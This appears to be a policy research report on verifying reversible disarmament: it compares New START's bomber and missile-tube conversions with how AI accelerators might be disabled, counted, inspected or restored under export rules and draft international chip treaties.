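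Russia's position also changed with the diplomacy. In March 2019 its Foreign Ministry accused Washington of the "illegal and unilateral reclassification of about a hundred strategic offensive systems" and said the parties must settle this before discussing an extension of the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Watch, March 20, 2019* (2019). Russia agreed to a five-year extension in February 2021 anyway, but two years later the Russian Foreign Ministry (2023) was still objecting to the "illegitimate exclusion" of American weapons from the count.

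The other side agreed to extend the treaty for five years, so it presumably did not think the American conversions had made the limits meaningless. Its complaint could still have been correct, even if it was also useful in bargaining, and American officials later confirmed that the bomber changes were easy to undo.

Russia's objection to four American "training silos" was weaker. These are replicas, at three missile bases, in which crews practice. New START covered "full-scale" silos used for training, and the United States said its replicas were not full-scale because they could not launch a missile. Podvig largely agreed, although he pointed out that the United States had reported the same silos as training launchers under START I. If the American account is right, the Air Force never removed a launch capability from these silos, so it has none to restore. Podvig also thought the claim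 would be easy to check, since one of the bases had once offered the public a tour.

### The inspections stopped

The American argument depended on Russia being able to keep inspecting, which it could not do in the treaty's last years. Inspections stopped with the Covid-19 pandemic, and the war in Ukraine kept them from resuming. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. In response, the United States stopped giving Russia its updated data on March 1, according to the State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025). From June 1, it also withheld notifications about missiles and launchers.

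Russia thus lost any chance to examine a converted tube or bomber up close, partly through its own decision. The converted tubes and bombers still didn't count toward the American total, because conversion had removed them permanently, whether or not anyone could still check them. If the Navy had filled the tubes with concrete, Russia could have relied on its earlier inspections with some confidence, but a 2018 report that a cover was bolted shut is weak evidence that it was still bolted shut in 2025.

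### What restoration would take

The Air Force estimated that the work would cost about $4.5 million for some 30 bombers, or roughly $150,000 each. Brian Knight, an official in the B-52 program office, told reporters in 2024 that "we know how to do it and it's relatively easy", according to Defense News. Technicians could probably do it during planned depot maintenance. Brigadier General Erik Quigley, who was in charge of bomber programs, said this would take some planning because the service usually sets the depot schedule two years ahead.

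Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot now at the Mitchell Institute, an aerospace think tank, thought the wiring was probably still in place and technicians could reinstall the parts they had removed. He described the partial conversion of the fleet as "a hedge against future uncertainty". Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, disagreed about the cost, saying restoration would take "a great deal of money". He also said the Defense Department did not want to restore the bombers, because it was already paying to keep the B-52s flying until 2050.

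Congress gave the Air Force the authority in section 1626 of the defense act for fiscal year 2025, which President Biden signed in December 2024. The process was to begin within 30 days of New START's expiry and finish by December 31, 2029 (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026, *After New START*). A Senate committee had wanted to order the Air Force to start, but the final bill only permitted it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Defense Policy Bill Sets Stage for Nuclear Expansion*. The bill also added $4.5 million for the work.

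The bombers could probably be restored faster than the 2029 deadline suggests. The Air Force converted 41 aircraft, including some in storage, in about a year and a half. If putting the parts back takes about as long as removing them did, restoring 30 bombers would take little more than a year. The longer timetable seems to reflect the maintenance schedule, which the government could change if it wanted the bombers sooner.

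Restoring nuclear capability to the 30 converted B-52Hs in active service would raise the number of nuclear-capable B-52Hs from 46 to 76. Another 10 converted bombers are in long-term storage. Each B-52H can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles, so the existing 46 have room for 920, but Scappatura and Tanter put the number of missiles assigned to the force at about 500. Until the Air Force built more missiles, the extra bombers would only let it spread the existing ones across more aircraft.

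Less is known about the submarine tubes. In June 2025 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2025) published a spending bill with $62 million to "convert Ohio-class submarine tubes to accept additional missiles". The Navy could not commit the money before March 1, 2026, 24 days after New START was due to expire. If the sum was meant to cover all 56 tubes, that is about $1.1 million per tube, some seven times the estimate for a bomber. The law Congress passed in July 2025 included funding for the Ohio-class submarines, according to Inside Government Contracts' *One Big Beautiful Bill Act Makes $150B Investment in Defense* (2025).

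Reopened tubes would also need missiles. In *FY 2027 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*, Vice Admiral Johnny Wolfe (2026) told a House subcommittee that making more of the current Trident was impractical because some of its parts were obsolete. The Navy would have to draw on its existing stock, which included 239 missiles outside launch tubes in March 2019. Flight tests have used up some Tridents since.

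### Since the treaty expired

New START ended on February 5, 2026. In September 2025, President Vladimir Putin had proposed that both sides keep to its numerical limits for another year without restoring the inspections. President Donald Trump at first called this a good idea, but on the day the treaty expired, he wrote that it was badly negotiated and that American experts should work on a new one instead, as The War Zone's *What The Sunset Of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* (2026) reported.

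That month Global Strike Command said it could make the whole B-52 fleet nuclear-capable "if directed by the President", according to The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. Neither the Air Force nor the Navy has since announced a decision to restore the converted weapons. About 42 of the 76 B-52Hs in service were certified for nuclear roles in June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Analyze Options for New Bomber* (2026). In September, the Russian state outlet Sputnik Brasil reported in *EUA dependem de B-52s envelhecidos* (2026) that an Air Force drive to get more B-52s ready to fly was also meant to expand the fleet's nuclear capability, but the Air Force has not confirmed this.

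The submarines also appear unchanged. In March Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, told senators that the Navy had 14 boats with 20 tubes each, according to Defense One's *More Columbia-class submarines?* (2026). In October Lieutenant Commander Andrea Howard gave the same number of working tubes per boat in *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* (2026).

The United States could still start restoring converted bombers and launchers without announcing it. Global Strike Command declined to comment on the posture of its forces, and the United States no longer has to send Russia the notifications about bombers and launchers that New START required. Russia can still look for antennas on the rear fuselage of aircraft that used to lack them. The Air Force would probably refit these antennas on a restored bomber, but no rule requires it to, and satellite images cannot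 show whether a closed launch tube contains a gas generator.

### Three standards

When Russia and the United States argued over whether converted weapons were "incapable", they used the word for three different standards without distinguishing them. A converted weapon can meet one of these standards while failing another.

The least demanding standard is present incapability, meaning that the item cannot now perform the mission the treaty counts it for. The launch tubes met this standard if the Navy did what Podvig described, since a missile cannot leave a sealed tube that has no means of ejecting it. The bombers probably met it too. Russia's published complaints were about what the United States might do later and what inspectors could not establish, and included no evidence that a converted weapon still worked.

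Confirmation requires that the other party be able to establish the incapability for itself. This was easier for the submarines' missile tubes than for the bombers. An inspector can see that a tube's cover is bolted and its generator is missing, and Russian engineers know how a submarine ejects a missile. On a B-52H, an inspector can see that a box is gone and some wires are capped. To conclude that the aircraft cannot arm a nuclear weapon, the inspector would also have to know that the box was essential and that no other circuit could do its job. That takes detailed knowledge of American arming systems, which the United States had strong reasons to keep secret. Confirmation also goes out of date, and it does so sooner when the owner can reverse the change quickly.

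A conversion resists restoration if reversing it would be slow, expensive or visible to the other side. Both conversions were weak by this standard. Restoring the bombers would have been cheap, and routine depot maintenance would have hidden the work. Reopening a tube would probably cost more, but the Navy would do most of the work inside the hull, out of sight. The value of a delay depends mainly on how long the other side needs to notice and respond. A conversion that takes a year to reverse is a useful safeguard if inspectors come every few months, but loses most of its value if they stop coming.

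New START required that a converted weapon be presently incapable of its nuclear role and that the other side be able to confirm this, but it set no standard for how difficult restoration had to be. Russia argued that the word "incapable" implied such a standard, and the United States could correctly reply that the treaty did not contain one. Negotiators who wanted a standard would have had to write it into the treaty, perhaps as a minimum time for restoration or a duty to destroy the parts that the owner removes. The Air Force had already destroyed the nuclear pylons it removed from the B-1B.

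## Has any rule or proposal let a disabled AI chip leave a limit?

In 2022, US export rules let NVIDIA bring the A800 below a licensing threshold by slowing down one part of the chip. The US government rewrote the threshold a year later. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would be much stricter, because it would keep counting a chip until inspectors had certified its destruction.

### The A800's slower link

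In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control office, began requiring a license to send the most powerful AI chips to China, and it presumed it would refuse most applications. The rule covered a chip only if it could exchange data with other processors at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions, and also scored at least 4,800 on the measure of arithmetic performance that the Bureau later named TPP.

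NVIDIA's A100 met both conditions. Its links ran at 600 gigabytes per second, and its 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, multiplied by 16, gave 4,992. NVIDIA could escape the rule by lowering either figure, and a 4 percent cut in arithmetic speed would have been enough. It instead slowed the links to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. The other main specifications stayed the same or nearly so, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*.

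The only kind of restoration the rule addressed was by software. It applied to chips that "have or are programmable to have" the faster links, so a chip that a customer could speed up by reprogramming still needed a license. New START had no equivalent provision for bombers. NVIDIA said the A800 met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it", according to Euronews (2022). HotHardware guessed that the company had added something like the lock it used to slow cryptocurrency mining on its gaming cards. The Commerce Department declined to comment on the chip.

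The thresholds did not require anyone to test that claim. For a chip's speeds, the Bureau used "the highest value the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure". The A800 had what the arms treaties call a functional difference from the A100, but the evidence for it was the manufacturer's own statement.

### The 2023 thresholds

The Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link-speed condition in October 2023, after learning that some chips outside the 2022 thresholds were nearly as good for training AI models as the chips inside them. From then on, a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more was controlled whatever the speed of its links. The A800 had the same arithmetic speed as the A100, with a TPP of 4,992, so the new rule covered it.

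The new rule also used performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its processor die in square millimeters. This stopped buyers from substituting many small chips for one large one. An upper tier covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their density was 5.92 or more. A lower tier covered some weaker data-center chips, which an exporter could send to China after notifying the Bureau and waiting 25 days for a possible objection.

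Performance density turns out to favor chips with disabled circuits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) told exporters to count the area of the whole logic die and leave out high-bandwidth memory. It made no exception for parts of the die that the maker had switched off. Disabling circuits therefore lowers the TPP while the area stays the same, and the density falls too. The H100's die measures 814 square millimeters, which gives these results for a chip with part of its arithmetic speed permanently removed:

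| Arithmetic speed left | TPP | Performance density | Position under the October 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15,824 | 19.4 | Upper tier |
| 50% | 7,912 | 9.7 | Upper tier |
| 30% | 4,747 | 5.8 | Lower tier |
| 15% | 2,374 | 2.9 | Outside both tiers |

NVIDIA's H20, which it designed for China after the 2023 rule, fits the last row almost exactly. It performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. It kept fast memory and fast links, which matter a great deal for running a finished model. In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that the H20 also needed a license, as did any other chip that matched its memory or link bandwidth.

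For the A800 and the H20, NVIDIA reduced the capability that the rule measured and kept as much of the rest as it could. Owners converting chips under a treaty would have an incentive to do the same. The US government could change its own rule in response, but the parties to a treaty would have to agree on any change.

The 2023 rule also exempted chips that were neither designed nor marketed for data centers, unless their TPP reached 4,800. The exemption therefore depended partly on how the maker advertised a chip. Under the arms treaties, an owner's description of a bomber had not counted as evidence.

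### The rules in late 2026

China can now, in principle, buy a chip that is more powerful than the A800 or the H20 and has nothing disabled. Under its January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security considers applications case by case for chips below its ceilings on TPP and memory bandwidth (6,500 gigabytes per second for the latter). NVIDIA's H200 is well below both. The conditions include a 25 percent tariff, a 50 percent cap on volume and third-party testing, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

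A license is still required. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance confirming that the requirement also applies outside China to companies that have their headquarters in China or whose parent companies do. NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25 but has since stopped shipping them, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, the company's interim chief executive, did not explain why or say whether the halt would be permanent.

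### Why the export rules are a weak precedent

NVIDIA slowed the A800 before selling it, so the Chinese buyer never had the faster version. Under a treaty, the owner would disable a fully working chip, probably in its own data center. The owner would know how the chip had performed and might still have the removed parts.

The incentives would also be different under a treaty. NVIDIA had a commercial reason to keep the A800 as fast as the rule allowed, but its customers, not NVIDIA, would have gained from restoring the links after the sale. The US government could also punish NVIDIA, an American company, for a false statement. Under a treaty, the state that converted its chips would itself gain from restoring them, and the other side could not punish it in the same way.

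No foreign inspector confirmed that the A800's links were slow, and none had a reason to, because the chip's maker was based in the country that wanted the restriction. The third-party testing in the 2026 rule comes closer to outside confirmation. But the testing is a condition of getting an export license, so it takes place before export and cannot show what a buyer later does to the chip.

Export law is less lenient about chips an owner wants to discard, and still controls them on their way to be destroyed. In its 2023 rule, the Bureau explained that handing a controlled item to another company for destruction changes its end use and end user, so the handover may need authorization. The owner can avoid this by having the contractor destroy the item on the owner's premises while the owner keeps control of it.

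### Counting a chip until its destruction

Article V of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applies a similar principle. It requires each country to move every cluster above the limit of 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities, and to give the treaty's inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, a register of the chips that is updated at least every 90 days. The draft sets no fixed ceiling on how many chips these facilities can hold, although it allows for limits on annual production. Removing a chip from the count therefore mainly means removing it from the register and from monitoring.

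Under Paragraph 7, chips that are "broken, defective, surplus, or otherwise decommissioned" count as working chips until the Technical Body has arranged certification of their destruction. The owner may destroy them only under inspectors' oversight and by a method that the Technical Body has approved, and a destruction certificate records the result. If a data center with 1,000 H100s replaced 30 that had failed, its register would show 1,030 chips until it had certificates for the 30 failed ones.

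The draft gives a broken chip no special status, which avoids the problem of owners faking a failure by loading the wrong firmware. This may seem harsh on an owner whose chips really have failed.

The paragraph also covers "rendering permanently inoperable", so the owner might not have to reduce the chip to fragments. The draft leaves the acceptable methods to an annex that the negotiators would have to write. Either way, the chip has to be eliminated. A chip that can no longer train models but can still run them is still operable and would stay on the register.

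Owners may not salvage or resell parts either, unless the Technical Body expressly allows it. The draft gives no reason, but another article requires monitoring of high-bandwidth memory production, and that monitoring would not cover memory taken from scrapped accelerators.

Other parts of the draft would also make conversion difficult. A cluster comes under monitoring if it exceeds either the computing capacity or the memory (1,280 gigabytes) of 16 H100s. If an owner permanently disabled half the tensor cores in 20 H100s, the cluster's computing capacity would fall to that of 10 H100s, but it would still have 1,600 gigabytes of memory and need monitoring. The memory limit also means that an owner could keep only 16 of the slower plug-in H100 cards outside monitoring, although 20 would fit under the limit on computing capacity. According to the notes to the draft, the agreement should also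 cover chips above the threshold if they "could be configured" for AI, so a conversion that the owner could reverse with new settings would not count.

### Chips that are switched off

Article VII of the draft separately covers working chips that inspectors cannot monitor well enough. If the Technical Body decides it cannot be sure a facility's chips are not doing prohibited work, the operator must power them off. Inspectors, or another approved method, must then continually verify that they stay off.

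A powered-off chip remains on the register. SALT II likewise counted weapons in storage, and both rules make sense because the owner has temporarily lost the use of the item but none of its capability. The owner can restore the chip by turning the power back on, so only the people or instruments watching it can provide assurance that it stays off. If inspectors left a hall of powered-off accelerators, the owner could start using them the same day, whereas the Air Force would still have needed parts and time to undo its conversions after New START inspections stopped.

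Article VII also allows the Technical Body to limit chips while they run, by restricting their links to other chips, their arithmetic speed, their memory bandwidth or the precision of their calculations. Restricting links is promising because training, at least with 2025 methods, needs much more communication between chips than running a model does. Scher and colleagues suggest that low-bandwidth cables could effectively confine chips to running models.

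The limit would probably have to be below the A800's 400 gigabytes per second between chips, because American regulators found that chips outside their 600-gigabyte threshold could still be nearly as useful for training. The draft defines a networked cluster using a figure of 25 gigabits (about 3 gigabytes) per second between servers. That is less than 1 percent of the A800's figure, although the two describe different parts of a system. Wherever the limits were set, the Technical Body would impose them inside monitored facilities, and a limited chip would stay on the register.

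Scher and colleagues rely on physical control because they think today's chips probably have vulnerabilities that would let an owner bypass remote monitoring. They regard centralization as the only feasible course short of destroying existing stockpiles. They cite a 2024 study by Aarne and colleagues, which estimated that it would take two to five years to develop ideal on-chip controls that could withstand a capable state cheating in secret. Less secure versions might be ready in months. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since that study, but hoped that engineers could retrofit existing chips in one to two years if the authorities were already tracking them. A separate section below discusses whether an electronic lock can show that a chip is disabled.

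The draft treaty's language on enforcement has softened. An earlier version on the website If Anyone Builds It said that centralization would make it easier to "destroy" the chips of a country that persistently violated the treaty. The November 2025 version says "disable" instead. Neither version provides a way to remove a disabled chip from the register.

### What other proposals include

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) categorizes the enforcement measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Several proposals would restrict what a chip can do. Harack and colleagues (2025) include firmware that needs a renewable license to keep running, and limits on the links between chips. Scher and Thiergart (2025) include both, as well as kill switches and limits on speed and precision. Baker and colleagues (2025) include none of these, and rely more on inspectors,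 cameras, monitoring devices and rerunning a sample of declared work.

None of the categories is a procedure for removing disabled, dismantled or repurposed chips from the count. This is weaker evidence than it looks that the proposals don't address the question. The categories are broad and have no place for Article V, paragraph 7 of Scher and colleagues' draft, so a proposal could contain a similar clause that the classification does not show. But if any of the eight proposals had a developed conversion procedure like New START's, the classification would probably have listed it among the hardware controls.

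Koopmanschap and Barten say the authorities would either bring a hidden facility under monitoring or dismantle it. They don't define dismantling in that passage or say whether the owner could keep the parts. For chips already under monitoring, the fallback is to power them off and, as a last resort, to shut down the whole facility. They consider a complete shutdown reliable because the operator can cut the power to every chip from a single point.

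### Should destruction be the only way out?

Under a destruction-only rule, inspectors have to establish only once that each chip has been destroyed. That evidence remains valid even if a later dispute or pandemic ends the inspections. The maker also does not have to reveal much about the chip's design. To accept a conversion, inspectors would need to know the design well enough to rule out any other way of recovering the lost capability, which was the difficulty with the B-52's arming circuits.

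At 2025 prices, a company that destroyed 10,000 of its H100s would lose about $310 million, which gives it a good reason to oppose the treaty and perhaps to hide some chips. Hiding them may be feasible. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, leaving 4.5 million untraced. They also say that satellites reliably detect data centers only above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A treaty would thus depend heavily on owners declaring smaller stocks, and they would be more willing to do so if they could keep something of value.

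Scher and colleagues address this problem differently, by letting owners keep using their chips under supervision. They considered destroying all AI chips, so that a country that broke the agreement would need longer to build a dangerous system because it would first have to make new chips. They judged that this delay was not clearly worth losing the chips' other uses. Under their scheme, an owner can therefore keep a chip's value without converting it, whereas the United States needed conversion when it had to keep its launchers within a limit of 800.

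Conversion would mainly spare the owner from monitoring. A hospital with 40 H100s might want to run existing models in its own building, but the draft could require it to move the chips to a larger data center and use them remotely. The hospital might be glad to give up the ability to train models if it could keep the chips on site. The benefit would be much greater under a treaty that capped each country's total number of AI chips, since each converted chip would let the country add another.

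Converted chips would then leave the monitored facilities for places where violations are hardest to detect. An owner could spread 10,000 of them over hundreds of sites, restore them in secret and bring them together in a cluster that satellites might miss. The converted B-52s never posed this problem, because Russia could find the aircraft even when it could not inspect their wiring.

Chips also lose their value faster than bombers do. Scher and colleagues put the typical life of an AI chip at a few years, whereas the Air Force plans to fly its B-52s until 2050. Converting a chip would therefore preserve much less future use than converting a bomber, so there is less reason to accept the risk that the chip will be restored. That risk would decline as the chips aged, but perhaps slowly, since Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the computing power needed for dangerous capabilities may fall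 over time.

For chips that would leave monitoring, destruction is the better rule until somebody demonstrates a conversion that inspectors can confirm and the owner cannot cheaply undo. Conversion is easier to defend for chips that remain on a register. A chip treaty could put converted accelerators under a separate limit, as START I did with its "former heavy bombers". Inspectors would check them less often than working chips but would keep the right to do so. Scher and colleagues' draft would allow such a category to be proposed, since its Technical Body can propose changes to definitions and safeguards, but the United States and China could each veto them.

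## Which parts of an accelerator can be removed so that an inspector can see the loss?

The draft AI agreements contain no procedure for converting an accelerator, so negotiators would have to start with the hardware. An owner could remove memory, remove the parts that link the chip to others, cut wiring or break the processor die. A useful conversion would stop the chip from being used to train large models but leave it able to run smaller ones.

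The New START dispute involved three standards: whether the item is incapable now, whether the other side can confirm that, and how hard it would be to restore. Removing memory is fairly easy to confirm and fairly hard to reverse, but a chip with half its memory can still train models. Removing the links between chips comes closer to eliminating the relevant capability but is easier to undo.

### How manufacturers attach the memory

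On a gaming graphics card, the memory chips sit in their own packages on the circuit board, and each has 32 data connections. A stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has 1,024, according to Micron, which makes both kinds. The extra connections let an HBM2E stack deliver 410 gigabytes per second, compared with 64 for a soldered GDDR6 chip.

More than 1,000 wires connect the processor to each stack of the newer HBM3E type, according to *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025). A circuit board can't fit that many wires in so small a space, so the manufacturer places the processor die and the stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin slab, usually of silicon, with very fine wiring. The manufacturer uses heat and pressure to attach the die and stacks to the interposer through microbumps, which are far smaller than the solder balls on a circuit board, and then fills the gaps around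 the bumps with resin that sets hard.

The stacks are also fragile. Manufacturers grind the memory dies inside them to about a twenty-fifth of the usual thickness, which makes the dies easy to warp (An and Zhao, 2026, *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era*).

To replace one stack, a technician would have to heat it free without warping its neighbors or loosening the processor die, then clean the resin off the interposer and realign more than 1,000 connections. Replacing a soldered memory chip also takes skill, but the steps are routine. The technician lifts the chip off with heat, cleans away the old solder, applies new solder balls through a stencil and heats the chip back into place.

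### An H200 with half its memory

Removing half the memory stacks from an NVIDIA H200 would halve its memory capacity and bandwidth, because each stack supplies an equal share of both.

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. For each token, the chip reads the model's numbers from memory, along with a stored record of the conversation so far. Patel and colleagues explain that this reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic. The speed for one user therefore has a ceiling:

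tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ (size of the model + size of the conversation record)

A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 gigabytes at two bytes each. If it uses all of them for every token and the conversation is short, the results are as follows:

| | Full H200 | H200 with half its stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity | 141 GB | 70.5 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4,800 GB/s | 2,400 GB/s |
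| Highest speed for one user | 80 tokens/s | 40 tokens/s |
| Memory left for conversation records | 81 GB | 10.5 GB |
| TPP | 15,832 | 15,832 |

The lost memory capacity could matter more than the lost speed. A chip normally serves many users at once, because it can read the model's weights once and use them for everyone. With 10.5 gigabytes left for conversation records instead of 81, it could serve only about an eighth as many users.

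Real chips run slower than their memory bandwidth would allow, so a single user might lose less than half the speed. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports tests of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, serving one user at a time. The H100 used 27 percent of its peak bandwidth, while the L4, a much smaller NVIDIA chip, used about 81 percent. As a result, the H100 was less than four times as fast as the L4, despite having 11 times the bandwidth. For a model with 405 billion parameters, *LIMINAL* (2025) calculates that quadrupling the bandwidth would roughly triple the speed.

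None of this would change a count based on TPP. The count would also be the same for the 40-gigabyte and 80-gigabyte versions of the A100, since AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces A100 80GB* lists the same arithmetic speeds for both. The two versions would differ under the memory limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

### Why losing memory does not stop training

Training depends less on memory bandwidth than text generation does, because the chip processes many pieces of text together and does a lot of arithmetic on each number it reads. Training needs a lot of memory capacity, but the owner can get that by spreading the model over more chips. Ten thousand H200s with half their memory removed would still hold 705 trillion bytes. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 trillion bytes, so it would fit many times over, even with the working data that training adds.

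Removing half the memory stacks would greatly reduce the chip's value for running models but leave it useful in a large training cluster. NVIDIA did the opposite with the H20, which kept its fast memory. Removing nearly all the memory would prevent training, but the chip would then be fit for very little.

### Seeing a missing stack

With the heat sink off, an inspector could see an empty space beside the processor die. A block in that space is harder to interpret because it may not be memory. Yole Group's teardown report on the A100 mentions a "filler die", a piece of silicon that takes up room in the package without storing anything. An owner might falsely tell inspectors that a functioning memory block was filler.

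X-rays could distinguish a memory stack from a plain piece of silicon, because only the stack has wires running vertically through its layers. *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (2026) compares three-dimensional scans of NVIDIA's Tesla P100, an older accelerator with memory on an interposer, at resolutions of 1.28 and 0.7 micrometers. The finer scan showed considerably more detail, but either resolution should be enough to find the vertical wires in a stack, which are about 40 micrometers apart.

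Software could speed up X-ray inspection. *Machine-learning based methodologies for 3d x-ray measurement, characterization and optimization* (2021) describes programs that located and measured hidden structures in X-ray scans of test packages that imitated high-bandwidth memory. Manufacturers also use acoustic microscopy, which sends ultrasound into a part and records the echoes from gaps and cracks. Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding* lists this method among those for inspecting bonded stacks. Acoustic microscopy might reveal poor joints under a stack that someone had reattached.

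Owners may not want inspectors to X-ray chips they intend to keep. *Quantum Diamond Microscopy for Non-Destructive Failure Analysis* (2025), which examined an iPhone chip, left the X-ray scan until last and classed it as destructive because of the radiation. This classification is cautious, since factories routinely X-ray chip packages, but it gives an owner grounds to refuse.

Counting the stacks does not reveal how much memory they hold, either. NVIDIA raised the A100's memory from 40 to 80 gigabytes by using denser stacks, without adding any. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) shows the maximum capacity of a single layer rising from 1 gibibyte to 4 over six generations. An owner who had lost half the stacks might recover the capacity by replacing the rest with denser ones, if the processor could work with them.

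### Putting memory back

Removing soldered memory would be a very weak conversion, because workshops already add such memory cheaply. Tom's Hardware's *$142 upgrade kit and spare modules* describes how a Russian technician doubled the memory of an RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, from 24 gigabytes to 48. The technician moved the processor and its 12 memory chips to a Chinese-made board with room for 12 more, then loaded leaked firmware that recognized the larger memory. The board costs $142 and the extra chips $24 each, or $430 in all, but the technician avoided paying for the chips by taking them from dead cards.

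The evidence for high-bandwidth memory is thinner. Patel and colleagues report that Chinese buyers desolder and reuse stacks that arrive inside packages, which gets around an American ban on exporting the stacks alone. But those packages, unlike an H100, seem designed to come apart. The research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted in SemiWiki's *Hei, where did you learn that trick Faraday?*, says the stacks sat beside a cheap processor die and suspects that weak solder with a low melting point held them in place.

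*Datacenter GPU Repair*, an undated advertisement for a workshop in Japan, offers to replace single memory stacks on H100s and H200s. It gives no test results, so it is weak evidence that anyone can do this reliably.

Tom's Hardware found A100s for sale on the Chinese second-hand market with 124 of the die's 128 processing blocks switched on, where the standard A100 has 108. One version also had a sixth memory stack, for a total of 96 gigabytes. The site suggested that companies might have secretly modified ordinary A100s, or that the cards were prototypes or a special order from NVIDIA, but it could not establish which. The cards therefore don't show that anyone has added a stack to a finished package or switched disabled blocks back on.

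The cards show how much two chips with the same die can differ. The 40-gigabyte version performs 358 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 5,728 instead of 4,992.

An owner with only a repair shop probably could not replace a missing stack. A country with its own packaging plants might be able to, although those plants work with new parts rather than used packages full of hardened resin.

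### Removing the links

Taking away the fast links would hamper large-scale training but leave the chip able to run any model that fits in its own memory.

On some older NVIDIA modules, the fast links have their own connector. *Reverse Engineering the Nvidia SXM2 Socket* (Benchoff, 2025) examines an adapter board that lets one such module run in an ordinary computer. The board has a connector for power and the link to the host computer, but the space for the fast-link connector is empty, and the module still works. An inspector could turn a converted module over and see that its fast-link connector was missing.

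If the socket that V100 modules use were removed, the owner could solder on another. NVIDIA keeps the socket's details confidential, but Benchoff worked most of them out with a multimeter and calipers. A listing on Alibaba offers a board that is supposed to join four V100 modules at full link speed. For the H100 cards that fit an ordinary server slot, a separate bridge joins two cards, and Lenovo Press lists it as an accessory. Surrendering the bridge would do little to stop the owner from joining the cards again if a replacement could be bought.

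On other modules, the links share connectors with connections the chip needs. Open Compute Project's *OAI-OAM Base Specification r2.0 v0.75*, an open standard for accelerator modules, provides two connectors with 172 pairs of signal contacts each. A module can have up to seven links to other modules, each with 16 lanes, and a lane needs one pair in each direction. Seven full links therefore need 7 × 16 × 2 = 224 pairs, more than one connector holds. At least some of the links must share a connector with the host link, so the owner of a fully linked module could not remove all seven by taking off one connector.

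Removing all the fast links would still leave the host link, which the chip needs to receive work. On an H100, the host link carries about 64 gigabytes per second in each direction. This is roughly a seventh of the speed of the fast links, but about 20 times the rate at which Scher and colleagues' draft treats servers as one networked cluster. Chips without fast links could therefore still train a large model through their host computers, but more slowly. To make them unable to do so, a treaty would also have to restrict the network equipment in the servers.

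### New boards for old chips

Another weakness of any change to the circuit board is that the owner can replace the board. The circuits that drive the links are inside the processor die, so they still work after the connector is removed.

Chinese factories already move processors between boards in large numbers. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards* describes a video of a production line where robotic arms lift the processors from gaming cards and other machines solder them, along with their memory, onto slimmer boards made for servers. TechPowerUp had earlier reported similar factories for the RTX 4090, based on posts by insiders on Baidu forums. An H100 package would be harder to move because it is larger and more delicate than these gaming chips, whose memory is soldered to the board separately. But the H100's memory is inside the package and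 would move with the processor, so the factory would not have to touch the microbumps.

By mid-2025, about a dozen firms in China were also repairing the accelerators themselves, including H100s and A100s, according to a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). One firm handled up to 500 chips a month and tested them in a room with space for 256 servers. It charged $1,400 to $2,800 per chip, less than a tenth of the price of a new H100. The firms repaired circuit boards, diagnosed and repaired memory faults, and replaced broken parts.

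The repair firms built their business without NVIDIA's help, and the volume of repairs suggests that customers find the service worthwhile, although NVIDIA told Reuters that using restricted products without its approved support was a "nonstarter, both technically and economically". A government restoring its own chips could presumably organize a larger operation.

A missing connector would satisfy an inspector on the day of the visit but would be weak evidence that the accelerator was still disabled a month later. Removing the code switch from the Air Force's B-52Hs had the same limitation.

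### Cutting the wiring

An owner could cut wires instead of removing parts. On a circuit board, how much harder this makes restoration depends on where the cut is. Tom's Hardware's *Dead RTX 5090 with a cracked PCB gets urgent surgery* describes how Northwest Repairs, an American workshop, revived a gaming card with broken wires inside its board. The technician ran three loose wires around the breaks, and the card then passed its stress tests. Tom's Hardware's *Dead RTX 4090 gets cooked beyond salvation* reports that the same shop failed to revive a different card with broken internal wires.

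Those loose wires carried power and simple on-off signals, whereas a fast link uses dozens of paired wires whose electrical properties have to match closely. The Open Compute Project's standard lets the resistance each pair presents to a signal vary by only 5 percent. Loose wires would be unlikely to meet that tolerance. The owner could still get around the cuts by moving the package to an intact board.

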